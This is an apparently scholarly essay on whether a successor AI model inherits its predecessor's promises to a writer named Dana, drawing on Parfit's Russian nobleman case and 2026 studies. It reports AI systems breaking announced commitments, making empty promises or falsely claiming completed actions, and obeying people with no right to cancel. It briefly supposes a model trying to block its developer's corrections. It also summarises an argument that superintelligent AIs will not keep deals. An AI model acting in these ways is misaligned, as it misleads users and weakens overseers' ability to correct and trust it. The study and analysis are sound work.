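Someone could accept that model B owes Dana something and still think the concept of a quasi-promise is unnecessary. Perhaps model B made its own promise, inherited a duty with the job, or must avoid disappointing expectations it knows about. These duties differ from a quasi-promise in when they begin, how advance notice affects them, and what they require.

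| Model B's duty | When it begins | If Dana gets a month's notice that the reviews will stop | What "review" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise of its own | When it makes the promise | It still owes the reviews | What B and Dana understood |
| A duty that comes with the role | When it takes over | Depends on the rules of the role | What those rules specify |
| A duty not to disappoint expectations | When it knows what Dana is relying on | It owes nothing more | What Dana expects |
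| A quasi-promise | When it takes over | It still owes the reviews | What A and Dana understood |

The duty not to disappoint is the easiest to distinguish from a quasi-promise. If the company's announcement has already persuaded Dana that nobody will review chapter seven, she has no expectation left to disappoint. A quasi-promise would still be in force, just as a borrower still owes the money after convincing the lender that he won't pay.

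If model B made its own promise, that promise would cover only what model B said. Suppose it tells Dana that it will keep reviewing her chapters, then sends her a paragraph of encouragement each week. It may have kept its own promise, but if it holds model A's promise, it has fallen short, because by week six Dana and model A both took a review to mean several pages of criticism.

The duty that comes with a role is much harder to separate from a quasi-promise. Suppose that, under the rules, each new assistant owes users whatever the last one promised them. Model B would then owe Dana a duty that started when it took over, with its content set by model A's words. That duty would be inherited, but it would also meet the definition of a quasi-promise. A rule that only required model B to follow the company's current instructions about old promises would not produce a quasi-promise, since model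 B would owe its compliance to the company.

A quasi-promise is probably best understood as a kind of inherited duty, in which the predecessor's promise determines what the successor owes and to whom. The concept is still useful because it separates questions about promises from the question of identity, as Parfit wanted to do for questions about survival and memory. If nobody can say whether an updated assistant is "really" model A, we can still ask whether it holds model A's commitments. For a newly trained model B, however, the only relation that seems able to carry the promise is a role with suitable rules. Shoemaker imagines a blood transfusion that gives a patient quasi-memories of a few of the donor's acts, and he doesn't think it would turn the patient into the donor. A few notes about Dana's book would connect model B to model A about as weakly.

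### Model B accepts, and model B refuses

Suppose the company moves Dana's account to model B on a Friday, with full notes. On Monday model B writes to her: "The last model agreed to weekly reviews and to keep your drafts from your co-author. I'm treating both as mine." From then on model B is bound on any view on which models can make promises at all, and Dana has little reason to care whether its predecessor's promises bind it too.

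Suppose the co-author asked for chapter five on Saturday and model B sent it. If model B's commitment began with Monday's message, it didn't break its word, though sending the chapter was still wrong because it knew that Dana had shared the chapter in confidence. If it already held model A's promise from Friday, it broke that promise and should tell Dana so on Monday. "Treating both as mine" could be a commitment to do so from now on or an admission that it was already bound. If model B isn't sure whether it was bound, it can honestly make the commitment without the admission.

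A more generous message would be risky for model B. If its notes mention the reviews but not the co-author, and it writes that it will honour everything the last model agreed to, it takes on a duty of secrecy it doesn't know about. People sometimes accept obligations without knowing the details, as when they buy a business with its debts, but they usually ask for a list of the debts first.

Suppose Monday's message is a refusal. Model B says that it is a new model, that it will review chapters when Dana asks but won't commit to a schedule, and that it will share drafts with her co-author if he wants them. The refusal can't settle whether model B was bound, because a borrower doesn't clear a loan by saying he doesn't regard it as his. If model B held the quasi-promise on Friday, it is only telling Dana that it intends to break it.

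If model B is newly trained and the company never let its assistants make commitments on behalf of the role, it probably held no commitment on Friday, and it may decline the weekly reviews if it gives Dana fair notice. If model B were instead a light update of model A, with the conversation, the plans and the character intact, its claim to have no commitment would be much less convincing, like one of the two people after the division telling the sister that he never promised her anything.

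If model B refuses to promise secrecy, it should still keep chapters one to six private, because it received them in confidence. Dana then knows that the terms have changed and can decide whether to paste in chapters seven to ten. If model B holds model A's promise, it owes her both the reviews and the secrecy, so she doesn't have to choose between them.

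## Who can cancel a promise: Parfit's Russian nobleman

Dana can end a commitment by releasing whoever owes it to her, but Model B can't end one by refusing it. It is harder to say who can cancel a promise when the promisee has changed a great deal or is gone. Parfit's best-known example about promises involves a promisee who has changed.

### What the nobleman asked of his wife

A young Russian of the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased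 to exist and that her husband is then only his later self. She promises. In middle age, his ideals gone, he asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise.

In this story the wife makes the promise to her husband, so the case is about whether a person who has changed can still cancel a promise made to him.

Parfit thinks the wife might well believe she has not been released from her promise. She may feel that she has obligations to two different people, and that doing what her husband now asks would betray the young man she married. Parfit compares her promise to one made to a friend to help his children. Once the friend has died, no one can cancel it.

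### Addicts, sailors and generals

A simpler explanation seems to be that the husband asked her in advance to ignore him. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs, she needn't treat his begging as a release or think that he has become a different person.

Parfit agrees about the smoker, but thinks the reason is that addiction clouds judgement. Extreme pain can do the same, and so can extraordinary temptation, like that of Odysseus, tied to the mast while the Sirens sang. Most people believe that a promisee whose judgement is clear can always cancel the promise, whatever its wording. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares this to military authority. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order, then tells them to forget that and retreat, they should retreat. Likewise, the words "even if I ask you" can't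 by themselves keep a promise in force.

The husband has changed his mind, and his judgement is unimpaired. If his wife shares the common view about release, she can believe she is still bound only if she thinks he is, in some sense, not the person she promised. She can think this if she sees him as a later self of the man she promised.

This argument works only if the common view has no exceptions, and it may have some. Pruss (2015), in *Promises without release*, imagines a manager who promises to fire an employee if he is inexcusably late once more to a meeting with senior management. The employee is late. The promise would have been pointless if the employee could now cancel it, so either it wasn't a promise or some promises don't allow release. Pruss explores the second possibility. He doesn't think promises with just any content can rule out release, since a promise to fire the employee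 if it rains during a full moon would normally not bind the manager at all.

The manager's words about lateness could easily be a threat in the form of a promise. The Russian's wife made no threat, because her husband wanted what she promised, so her case may be a better example of a promise that its recipient cannot cancel. If so, she could be bound to the same man who is asking her to revoke the document, and Parfit would not need to appeal to later selves to explain why her husband cannot release her.

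Parfit also mainly describes what the wife believes and feels. He points out that she can't choose these beliefs, and compares her to a historian who finds it more accurate to divide Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union. But a wife can sincerely feel bound to a young man who no longer exists and still not be bound, just as people can feel guilty about things that weren't their fault.

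The example is also more persuasive because of the young man's ideals. Suppose instead that a hard-hearted heir fears he will grow generous, and makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away. In middle age he becomes a socialist and asks her to release him. The two cases have the same structure, but few readers would want her to refuse. Parfit could reply that she is bound too, but that the peasants' need outweighs her promise. Even so, some of the sympathy for the nobleman's wife probably comes from thinking that the young man was right about the land. In the 1984 version, the young man calls his future self "corrupted", a word that doesn't appear in the 1973 essay.

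### Beck's objections

Simon Beck, in *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), thinks Parfit makes the case look much simpler than Parfit's own view allows. Beck accepts for the sake of argument that people can bind only themselves and that only the promisee can release a promisor, then asks what follows if promises hold between selves rather than whole persons.

Beck first objects to the document. If the wife isn't released from her promise, a middle-aged man loses his estates because of what a young man arranged. But if one self can't commit another, the young man could sign away only the land he would inherit while still the same self, and nobody would ever ask to revoke the document. Beck thinks Parfit uses the rule that only the promisee can cancel a promise while breaking the rule that people can't bind others. Unless Parfit can explain why he keeps one rule and breaks the other, he is using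 a new concept of promising.

Parfit can answer much of this. The young man didn't promise the land to anyone. He signed a document, and the law that gives it effect doesn't distinguish between earlier and later selves. His wife's promise doesn't commit him to anything either, since it only commits her not to use a power she has. Parfit found it plausible that a self can't bind later ones, but he didn't make this a strict rule, and he allowed that later selves might inherit commitments. But he doesn't explain what gives the young man a moral right to dispose of the land. A farmer may give away his farm even if this disappoints his children, because the farm is his. If we take talk of later selves literally, the young Russian may be giving away land that belongs to someone else.

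Beck next points out that the wife changes too. He reckons that about twenty years pass between the promise and the request, and Parfit himself says that psychological connections weaken considerably over twenty years. If the wife also has a later self, that self never promised anything. Beck admits that this argument may be too quick, since Parfit warns against talking too readily of new selves. He also notes that the wife hasn't lost her ideals as her husband has, but suspects that this matters less than it seems. Parfit included that difference on purpose, because he was discussing a promisee who changes much more than the promisor, a case he said would be rare. But Parfit also holds that a promise weakens as the promisor's connections to her past weaken, so he has to accept that the wife is less firmly bound than she was when she promised.

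Parfit seems least able to answer the objection that the husband lost only part of himself. When he lost his socialism, he didn't lose all his memories, other traits or other projects, and his wife made her promise to the whole man. If she keeps some of her obligation because she is still partly connected to the woman who promised, then he should keep some of his power to cancel it. Beck says nobody can tell whether his remaining power offsets her remaining obligation.

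Some invented numbers show why. Say the wife's obligation has fallen to 70 per cent of its original strength, and the husband keeps 40 per cent of his power to release her. If his release removes 40 per cent of whatever obligation is left, she is still bound at

0.7 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.42

If it removes 40 points from the 70, the wife is bound to degree 0.3. Nothing in Parfit's account favours either calculation. It is also unclear what 40 per cent of a power would be, since she must either sign the revocation or refuse. Perhaps her husband's request gives her some reason to sign and the young man's wishes give her some reason to refuse, but then the promise no longer settles what she should do.

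Parfit might reply that the young man said his ideals were essential to him, so losing them matters more than anything that stayed the same. But this lets a promisee decide what will count as his ceasing to exist, and people are often wrong about what is essential to them. A man who says he would be nobody without his work may retire and be much the same afterward.

Beck adds a puzzle about the marriage. Revoking the document requires the consent of the Russian's wife. If she has a new self, that self never took the marriage vows, so she isn't his wife and can't revoke it. If she has the same self but her husband has ceased to exist, she is his widow and can't revoke it either. The puzzle is clever but does little damage to Parfit's argument. Whoever signed the register is legally his wife, and Parfit says that the loss of a self is like death only in certain ways. As Beck notes, couples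 could also promise themselves to each other and to all the other's later selves, which would solve the widow case.

They couldn't do the same for the promisor, which leads to Beck's last complaint. If no wording can commit the promisor's later selves, nobody in Parfit's world can sincerely make a long-term promise. Parfit partly accepts this, writing in 1973 that his view makes it more plausible that only short-term promises carry moral weight. Beck's conclusion is probably too strong, because someone can sincerely promise to do something in thirty years while knowing that it may come to matter less to him. A model that makes an open-ended promise when the company has already scheduled its retirement is in a worse position, because it can expect to be gone and not merely changed.

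### A successor who says it doesn't matter

The Russian case applies most directly to promises made to a model. Suppose model A, shortly before its retirement, asks the company to promise never to use Dana's drafts to train later models, even if a later model says it would be fine. The company promises, and a year later it asks model B, which says that it has no objection and that the company needn't keep the promise.

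Receiving a promise takes less than making one, so the company may have promised something to model A even if model A cannot make promises itself. Parents make promises to children who are too young to make any, and are still expected to keep them. But a promise does seem to require a recipient to whom something can matter, and nobody knows whether anything matters to a model. If nothing does, the company owes its promise at most to Dana, and only if somebody told her about it and she accepted it. In that case, only she can cancel it.

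If a promise was made to model A and model B is newly trained, model B can't cancel it, because model B was never party to it. This conclusion doesn't depend on Parfit's idea of later selves. It also applies to promises from users. If Dana told model A that she would mention its help in her preface, model B can't release her from that promise by telling her not to bother, any more than her co-author could.

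A light update is a harder case. Suppose the company trains model A further, producing a model B with the same memories, manner and skills but less concern for keeping drafts private. This is very close to the case of the Russian, who kept nearly everything except the ideal the promise was meant to protect. Beck's point about what remains then counts in model B's favour. If B is still largely A, it is hard to see why B should have no say at all over a promise made to A.

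Korsgaard's distinction between changes that people make in themselves and changes imposed on them gives a reason to treat the two cases differently. On her view, a husband who argued himself out of socialism would be the same man with a new opinion, so his wife should accept his release. But he might have drifted into his new views, as people often do when they come into money, and Korsgaard doesn't settle how to treat changes that people neither choose nor have imposed on them by a surgeon. Model B's case is clearer, because the company's engineers lowered the model's concern for privacy and model A had no part in the decision. So Korsgaard's account may release the wife, but it leaves the company bound.

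There is also a reason not to accept B's consent that doesn't depend on any view of identity. The company made the promise, and it also decides what model B will be like. If B's consent were enough, the company could get out of any promise to a model by training the next one not to mind. A borrower who drugs his lender until she says "forget about the money" still owes it. The Russian's wife, by contrast, had no such control over what her husband would become.

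The wife could not go back and ask the young man, but if the company has kept model A's weights, it can run model A again, show it the original conversation and ask whether it still wants the promise kept. The answer isn't reliable evidence of what the promisee wants, because the company writes the question and, like a user who edits her messages, can keep rewording it until some copy of A agrees.

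This doesn't mean that the company should make every promise a model asks for. The hard-hearted heir tried to stop his later self from becoming more generous, and a model could likewise try to stop its developer from correcting a fault in its successors. If the company has good reason to make a change, it would do better to refuse the promise than to make it and look for someone to cancel it later.

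### Cancelling without the promisee

The reverse is more likely. Suppose model A owes Dana reviews and secrecy, and somebody on A's side claims to have cancelled both. Model B might tell her, "I've closed the arrangement you had with the previous model."

If models A and B are two promisors, B has no say over what A owed Dana. If they are one, B would be cancelling its own promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* uses a five-dollar debt to explain what is wrong with that. If I owe you the money, you can waive the debt. If I owe it to myself, I could waive it whenever I liked, and an obligation that I can escape at will is "like a prison with an open gate". Philosophers disagree about whether people can have such obligations to themselves, but Dana's case is simpler, because the model has the obligation and Dana is the one who can waive it. Model B therefore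 can't cancel the promises in either case, and can at most show that they were never its own.

*Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation* argues that someone can take on an obligation to another person while keeping the power to release herself from it. It calls this a commitment, in a narrower sense than the usual one, and distinguishes it from a promise. Someone who tells a neighbour, "I'm committed to helping with the fence, though I may have to change my mind," might have made one. If model A offered the reviews as a commitment in this sense, it could have withdrawn the offer in week three, and a model B that inherited the obligation would presumably inherit the power to end it. Dana would have had a much weaker assurance than she thought. But "I will never show your drafts to your co-author" leaves little room for a change of mind, so this reading fits the promise of secrecy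 poorly.

The company is in a stronger position than model B because it can write rules. On the account Wei and colleagues use, the operator's policy can give someone other than the promisee the power to cancel a commitment. If Dana knew from the beginning that the company could end any arrangement when it retired a model, she accepted an offer with that condition. But if the company adds the rule after she has accepted, it is changing the terms of someone else's right. Similarly, a landlord can add a break clause to a lease only before the tenant signs it.

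Companies may also confuse announcing a fact with releasing a model from a promise. When the company says that it has retired model A, it reports a fact that may make it impossible for A to review chapter seven. Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference with a colleague who says that a meeting room is closed on Friday. He needs no special standing because he is supplying information, though the assistant should check that he is right before dropping the booking. If the room is closed, nobody can book it, but the person who wanted it hasn't cancelled the request and should be told what happened. Similarly, retiring model A leaves open whether Dana is owed a substitute or an apology. It doesn't affect the promise of secrecy, which can still be kept.

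Dana, however, can cancel one promise and leave the other in force. If she tells model B that she has found a human reader for the last four chapters, no one is bound any longer by the promise to review them, including the company if it was the promisor. The promise to keep her drafts confidential still holds.

### Whether models know who can release them

Whatever the right rule is, a promise is worth little to Dana if her assistant drops it whenever somebody tells it to. In October 2026, Wei and colleagues tested whether six language models do this in simulated workplace chats. Each chat used a single model throughout, so the results don't directly show whether a successor keeps its predecessor's promises.

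In each episode, a member of a team asks the shared assistant to do something once a condition is met, such as ordering equipment when a supplier's quote arrives. The transcript already contains the assistant's promise, worded identically each time. Somebody may then try to cancel it. This could be the person who made the request, a colleague she named to decide, another colleague, her manager or a bot. In some episodes nobody cancels, and in others a colleague reports a cancellation second-hand or claims that the task has become impossible. Later the condition comes true, and the researchers record whether the assistant acts.

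The 1,440 episodes combine 15 such situations with two operator policies, two delay lengths, eight kinds of task and three wordings of each. The researchers used 360 episodes to tune the prompts and reported results on the other 1,080. One policy had no rule about cancelling. Under the other, only the requester or someone she names may cancel, a manager has no such authority by default, and the assistant should check other cancellations with the requester.

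The models could fail by carrying out a promise that the requester or her delegate had cancelled, or by dropping one because someone without the right to cancel it had tried to. The researchers also gave five of the models a ledger in which to record what they had promised, to whom, and whether each promise was still open.

| Model | Acts after a valid cancellation: no policy | With the policy | With a ledger and no policy | Drops the promise after an invalid cancellation: no policy | With the policy |
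|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 62% | 6% | 18% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 43% | 4% | 19% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 25% | 24% | 61% | 56% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% | 49% | 0% | 58% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 8% | 0% | 64% | 21% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% | 0% | not tested | 28% | 1% |

The last two columns count only episodes in which the assistant didn't check with the requester first. They also include some cases where the assistant simply forgot the promise. Llama dropped 64 per cent of the promises that nobody had tried to cancel, so its 61 per cent probably has little to do with obeying the wrong person. The first of these columns leaves out the manager, because without a policy it isn't clear whether a manager may cancel.

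The smaller models often accepted a cancellation and then carried out the task a few messages later. Wei and colleagues think these models lost track of the cancellation. The larger models kept track, but tended to do what the last person told them. When an ordinary colleague cancelled directly and there was no policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 per cent of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83 per cent. The same pattern appeared when two small models could reason at length before answering. Gemma acted after a valid cancellation in only 9 per cent of runs, down from 53, but became more likely to drop a promise when the wrong person cancelled it.

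The written policy largely stopped the larger models from deferring in this way, but it didn't help the smaller ones remember a cancellation, and gpt-6-luna got worse at it. Most of the models were also easy to mislead in the other direction. When the requester had cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models acted on the colleague's word in 67 to 100 per cent of runs without a policy, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8 per cent.

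With the ledger, four of the five models almost entirely stopped acting on cancelled promises, as the table shows. But without a policy, the models recorded an invalid cancellation as valid in 42 to 85 per cent of runs, and then relied on the record. Gemma's rate of wrongly dropping promises, after subtracting those it would have forgotten anyway, rose from 11 to 55 per cent. All five models did better overall with both the ledger and the policy than with the policy alone, but the gain was clearly larger than the margin of error only for gpt-6-luna, whose accuracy rose from 49 to 83 per cent. Llama still recorded 68 per cent of the invalid cancellations as valid.

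The contents of the record also mattered. When the researchers themselves supplied a note listing only what the assistant had promised and to whom, Gemma acted on cancelled promises in 74 per cent of runs, up from 53 per cent. The promise still appeared open in that note. When the researchers added a line recording the cancellation, the rate fell to 32 per cent.

The experiment used scripted English conversations about office tasks and ran most episodes only once. One kind of task also had a flaw. The assistant had to post an announcement but didn't have the text, so some models asked for it and never posted. This flaw accounts for all the promises gpt-6.1-sol dropped when nobody had cancelled them.

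The researchers wrote the promises that the models kept or dropped, and put them in the transcripts as the models' own words. Model B would see model A's promises in the same way if the company moved Dana's old conversation to it. However, no episode told a model that another model had made the promise, and a model that knew this might take the promise less seriously. Even if it didn't, the experiment suggests that Dana's co-author might only have to tell model B that the drafts no longer need to stay private for it to drop the promise. None of the eight tasks involved secrecy, though, and a model may keep a promise of secrecy more carefully than a promise about a room booking.

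## Judging a case and handing promises over to a new model

Anyone who has to settle a dispute like Dana's can save effort by taking the questions in order. Before anything else, check what model B has told her. If it has said that it will go on with the reviews and keep her drafts private, it has made its own promise, and model A's words matter only for anything that went wrong earlier. If it hasn't, these questions remain:

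1. Was there a promise? Dana needs words that commit somebody to something, and she must have accepted them. A prediction isn't enough, and neither is a line that a character speaks in a story.
2. Whose promise was it? The main candidates are the conversation thread, model A and the company. If the company made it, the change of model makes no difference and the fourth question drops out.
3. Has anyone with the right to cancel it done so? Normally only Dana has that right, and retiring model A doesn't cancel anything.
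4. What connects model B to the promisor? Weights that descend from model A's, a record of the conversation, or a role whose rules pass on commitments might each count. Resemblance alone doesn't.
5. Who is bound now, and to do what? Each promise needs its own answer, since Dana may have cancelled the reviews and still want secrecy.

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the last two questions. Some hold that a promise binds only the one who made it. Others hold that a successor's obligation weakens as its psychological connection to the promisor weakens. Still others hold that the obligation falls on whoever encouraged the promisee's expectations, or that the company was bound all along.

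### Eight versions of Dana's case

The table shows who owes Dana the two promises on each of these positions. She has cancelled neither, and model B is newly trained and has promised nothing. In the last four rows, a rival company made model B, and Dana moved her project there herself, with or without the old transcript. Any character the two models share comes from similar training, not from model A's answers.

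| Model B | Only the identical promisor is bound | Obligation follows connectedness | Obligation follows encouraged expectations | The company is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same company, same character, notes | A, now retired | B, weakly | The company, and B if it carries on as before | The company |
| Same company, same character, no notes | A, now retired | Nobody else | The company | The company |
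| Same company, different character, notes | A, now retired | B, weakly | The company, and B if it carries on as before | The company |
| Same company, different character, no notes | A, now retired | Nobody else | The company | The company |
| Rival company, same character, notes | A, now retired | B, weakly | The old company, and B if it carries on as before | The old company |
| Rival company, same character, no notes | A, now retired | Nobody else | The old company | The old company |
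| Rival company, different character, notes | A, now retired | B, weakly | The old company, and B if it carries on as before | The old company |
| Rival company, different character, no notes | A, now retired | Nobody else | The old company | The old company |

Character doesn't change any entry, although it will probably have a large effect on what B does. If the company had trained B on A's answers, their shared character would be a real connection, and B might be slightly bound even without notes. If B were a light update of A, B would be strongly bound in the connectedness column, and many people would also call it the same promisor as A.

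On the identity view, nobody will do the four reviews unless the company restarts model A. More oddly, model A keeps its promise of secrecy even though model B sends the co-author chapter five, because model A itself never shows him anything.

On the connectedness view, Dana has a weak claim to have both promises kept whenever B has the notes. A modest reason, such as a company rule against fixed schedules, could outweigh the promise of reviews, and an urgent request from the publisher could outweigh the promise of secrecy. The rows for the rival company count against this view, because B's only link to A in those rows is a text that Dana pasted in. A defender could require a stronger link, such as weights that descend from A's, but then no version of B in the table would be bound.

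If obligations come from the expectations someone has encouraged, fair notice would be enough to end the promise of reviews, because Dana can look for another reader. But notice comes too late for the six chapters she has already handed over, so whoever encouraged her to share them would still have to keep them private.

If the company is bound, it must keep both promises to Dana whichever model is running. But its duty of secrecy doesn't bind the rival, so in the last four rows she needs a new assurance before she uploads anything. If a writing app had supplied the assistant and switched from one developer's model to another's, the company in the last column would normally be the app's operator.

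### What model A can honestly offer

Model A can prevent some of these disputes by promising only what it can assure. It could offer to review each chapter Dana pastes in for as long as it runs her assistant, rather than for ten weeks, and to record the arrangement for the next model. She could then line up a human reader for the last chapters. But she gets less assurance than she wanted, and model A has to know facts about its own situation that companies rarely give it.

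In *Empty Commitments* (October 2026), Tang, Shen and colleagues measured how often models make promises they have no means of keeping. A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" usually won't run again until the user writes. The researchers call this an empty commitment, a promise of later action that nothing in the assistant's tools or runtime can carry out. The assistant may lack the means (such as an email tool), may not be running at the time, or may be promising something on behalf of a person it can't instruct.

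They wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises, such as asking to be reminded to pay rent, to be told when a software build finishes, or to have an allergy remembered for next time. They put the requests to assistants with different tools. In half the runs, they gave the model a few plain facts about its runtime, such as that it ran only when the user sent a message. In the other half, they told it nothing about its runtime. Four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters gave 23,440 responses. A response failed if it made an empty commitment, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or promised something feasible without using the tool that would make it happen.

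| What the assistant had | Failed responses, with no facts about the runtime |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| A clock, a calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| Those tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Those tools and a memory that lasts between sessions | 28.8% |
| Those tools and a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, the failure rate ranged from about 35 per cent for Qwen3.5 to 60 per cent for Ministral 3. Requests to remember something for next time failed most often, in 82 per cent of responses. The failure rate without tools was only 4.4 per cent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-6.1 Sol, mostly because it explained what it couldn't do.

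GPT-6.1 Sol also judged every response, including its own, and it flagged more replies as failures than human judges did. Even if all of those disagreements count as successes, the smaller models failed in at least 31.5 per cent of their responses without tools. The researchers also wrote just over half of the requests from templates, and those produced more failures than the requests from real voice commands and customer-support data.

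No test involved a retirement, but the definition extends to one easily. If the company had already scheduled model A's retirement for the end of week six, model A's offer to review chapters seven to ten was empty from the start. If the company chose the date later, the offer was sound when model A made it but went unkept. "The next model will take over the reviews" is a promise that commits another model. Tang et al. count a promise that a colleague will call back as feasible if the assistant can file a ticket, and as properly backed only if it files one in the same reply. Model A could similarly back a promise about its successor by entering it in a record that the successor has to follow.

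Telling the smaller models the facts about their runtime cut their failure rate without tools from 45.9 to 25 per cent, but made no difference once they had a scheduler. A stricter instruction never to promise an action they hadn't scheduled cut failures by about 41 percentage points without tools. With a scheduler, it cut failures by 4.4 points and raised refusals of feasible requests by 8.8 points. Having the model rewrite each reply that an automatic checker flagged worked better. It cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 with a scheduler, and refusals with a scheduler rose by less than one point. So a company could tell model A its retirement date, but it should check that the model doesn't then decline to review chapter two.

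An empty promise can hurt someone before the model that made it is retired. Bond (2026), in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*, reports on Micky Small, a Californian screenwriter who had been using ChatGPT for her scripts. In spring 2025, speaking as a character called Solara, ChatGPT told her that her soulmate would meet her at a beach on April 27. Nobody came. ChatGPT dropped the character and told her in its ordinary voice that the meeting had never been real, then went back to being Solara and made excuses. In May it sent her to a Los Angeles bookstore, and nobody came then either. OpenAI had not yet retired GPT-4o, the model she was using.

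### What the company can pass on

The company can record promises as its models make them, give the record to the next model, and tell users what will happen to their arrangements. Neither model can do any of these things alone.

The record has to list what is still owed. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a cheap model starts a task and a stronger one finishes it. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The first model pays, and the second takes over before the receipt has gone out. If the second model starts again, it pays twice. If it sees the payment and reports success, the user never gets the receipt. Handing over the whole transcript doesn't prevent either mistake, because it doesn't separate what is finished from what is owed.

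The method lists settled choices, completed actions and open obligations before the second model proposes anything. The second model must then submit a complete plan, and the software lets it make changes only if the plan covers the list. Across five test environments, one pair of models using the method scored 70.8 per cent at about a third of the cost of the stronger model working alone, which scored 69.6 per cent. The method can't recover an obligation that the list left out. In an audit, it recovered 62 of 68 obligations to make lasting changes.

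These handoffs happened within single tasks, but Dana's promises last much longer. Her reviews would go on the list as open obligations. Secrecy is more like the user's choice of invoice, which the new model must respect throughout and can never mark as done.

Summaries are a poor way to pass on this kind of requirement. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed that one model had spotted an unmet safety condition that should block an action, then varied the handoff to the next model. When the handoff stated the condition directly as part of the task's current state, it survived every time. When the condition was passed on through a compressed summary or a merged plan, it repeatedly became a caveat that the next model could mention and then ignore. A summary could easily turn "Never show the drafts to the co-author" into "Dana is careful about her drafts"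 in the same way.

A company has reasons to hesitate about keeping a list of promises, though. If the co-author can read the project's shared notes, an entry about secrecy would reveal what Dana wanted to hide, so the list has to be private to her. The company's lawyers may also prefer not to have a list, because it shows the company what bargains its models have struck and could make it easier to hold the company to them, which is a reason for Dana to want one. The company also has to tell its models who may cancel an entry, because in tests by Wei and colleagues the larger models often dropped a promise when someone with no right to cancel it told them to.

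Telling users beforehand takes little effort, and failing to do so can hurt them. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT for most users without warning, and some users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13 per cent described dependence on the model for work, and about 27 per cent described an attachment to it. One user called it a partner in a creative business and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had chosen to post under the protest's hashtag, so the percentages don't describe users in general.

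OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. TIME quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that if the company ever did retire the model, "we will give plenty of notice". When OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, users had fifteen days' warning, and it is debatable whether that was plenty. OpenAI (2026) pointed out that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but somebody in the middle of a ten-week project would probably have wanted longer. The question of who inherited Altman's promise doesn't arise, because he made it on behalf of a company that still exists.

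Some model changes have no date that a company could announce. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected. So GPT-4o could have given an assurance in one message and another model could have answered the next. Wu also collected 61,846 posts from the GPT-4o protest between August 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that users don't necessarily see a newer version as a replacement for the old one.

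Nevertheless, there seems to be no published account of a user who lost a specific promise when a company retired a model, though neither Lai nor Wu was looking for one. Users mostly describe losing a way of working or a companion, and some try to carry it over themselves. *My Boyfriend is AI*, a 2025 study of an online community for people with AI partners, found that members used their own rituals to keep a companion going after an update. There may be no documented cases because models seldom make lasting promises, or because users who lose one treat it as one more thing the old model did better. Product design could also be a reason, since *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that companion platforms treat relationships as indefinite and don't plan how they will end.

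### What model B can say

If model B finds the promises in its notes, it can adopt them, ask Dana to cancel them, or explain why it won't keep them.

Adopting the earlier model's promises is usually best for Dana, because it binds B whether or not a model inherits them. B should first check that it can keep them. If it offers a review every Monday but can't act until she writes, it is making a promise it can't keep.

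Asking Dana to cancel the promises leaves the decision to the person entitled to make it, and she may already have found another reader. But she might agree only because she thinks she can't get the reviews anyway, and a company could train its models to ask in a way that makes it easy to agree. B should tell her that she can still have the reviews, if that is true, and ask about each promise separately. It should also ask her in a conversation that the co-author can't read.

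If B explains that it won't review on a schedule, Dana at least has time to make other plans, though the explanation doesn't cancel the promise. If the promise was to keep a secret, B has to explain that it won't keep it before sharing anything.

Models don't reliably volunteer any of this. In Wei and colleagues' tests, when a colleague the requester had named cancelled a task, models without a written policy told the requester in at most 19 per cent of runs. A policy requiring this raised the figure to between 16 and 88 per cent, depending on the model.

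### Whether AIs will keep their promises

The verdicts in the table are about what model B owes Dana, not what it will do. It could break a promise that binds it, or review every chapter even though it owes her nothing. Evidence about an assistant's behaviour helps Dana decide how far to rely on it, but doesn't settle what it owes her.

Some of that evidence is discouraging. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine leading models in six simple games where players publicly announce a move and can then privately make a different one. The models departed from the announced move in about 56.6 per cent of scenarios, and most of them broke promises without mentioning it. Some departures helped everyone, so the figure doesn't measure selfishness. The games also lasted one round, so a broken promise had no later consequences.

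Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect much worse from more capable systems. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider a deal in which humans let a young AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a share of the future. They advise against it for these reasons:

- People keep promises partly because evolution gave them a dislike of cheating, which was a crude way of protecting their reputations. Training is unlikely to give an AI the same instinct.
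- Once an AI is superintelligent, nobody can punish it for breaking its word, so it has no practical reason to keep it.
- Even if some AIs could bind themselves, people couldn't tell them from those that were lying or mistaken about what they would later do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car from a salesman who can tell that the buyer knows nothing about cars.

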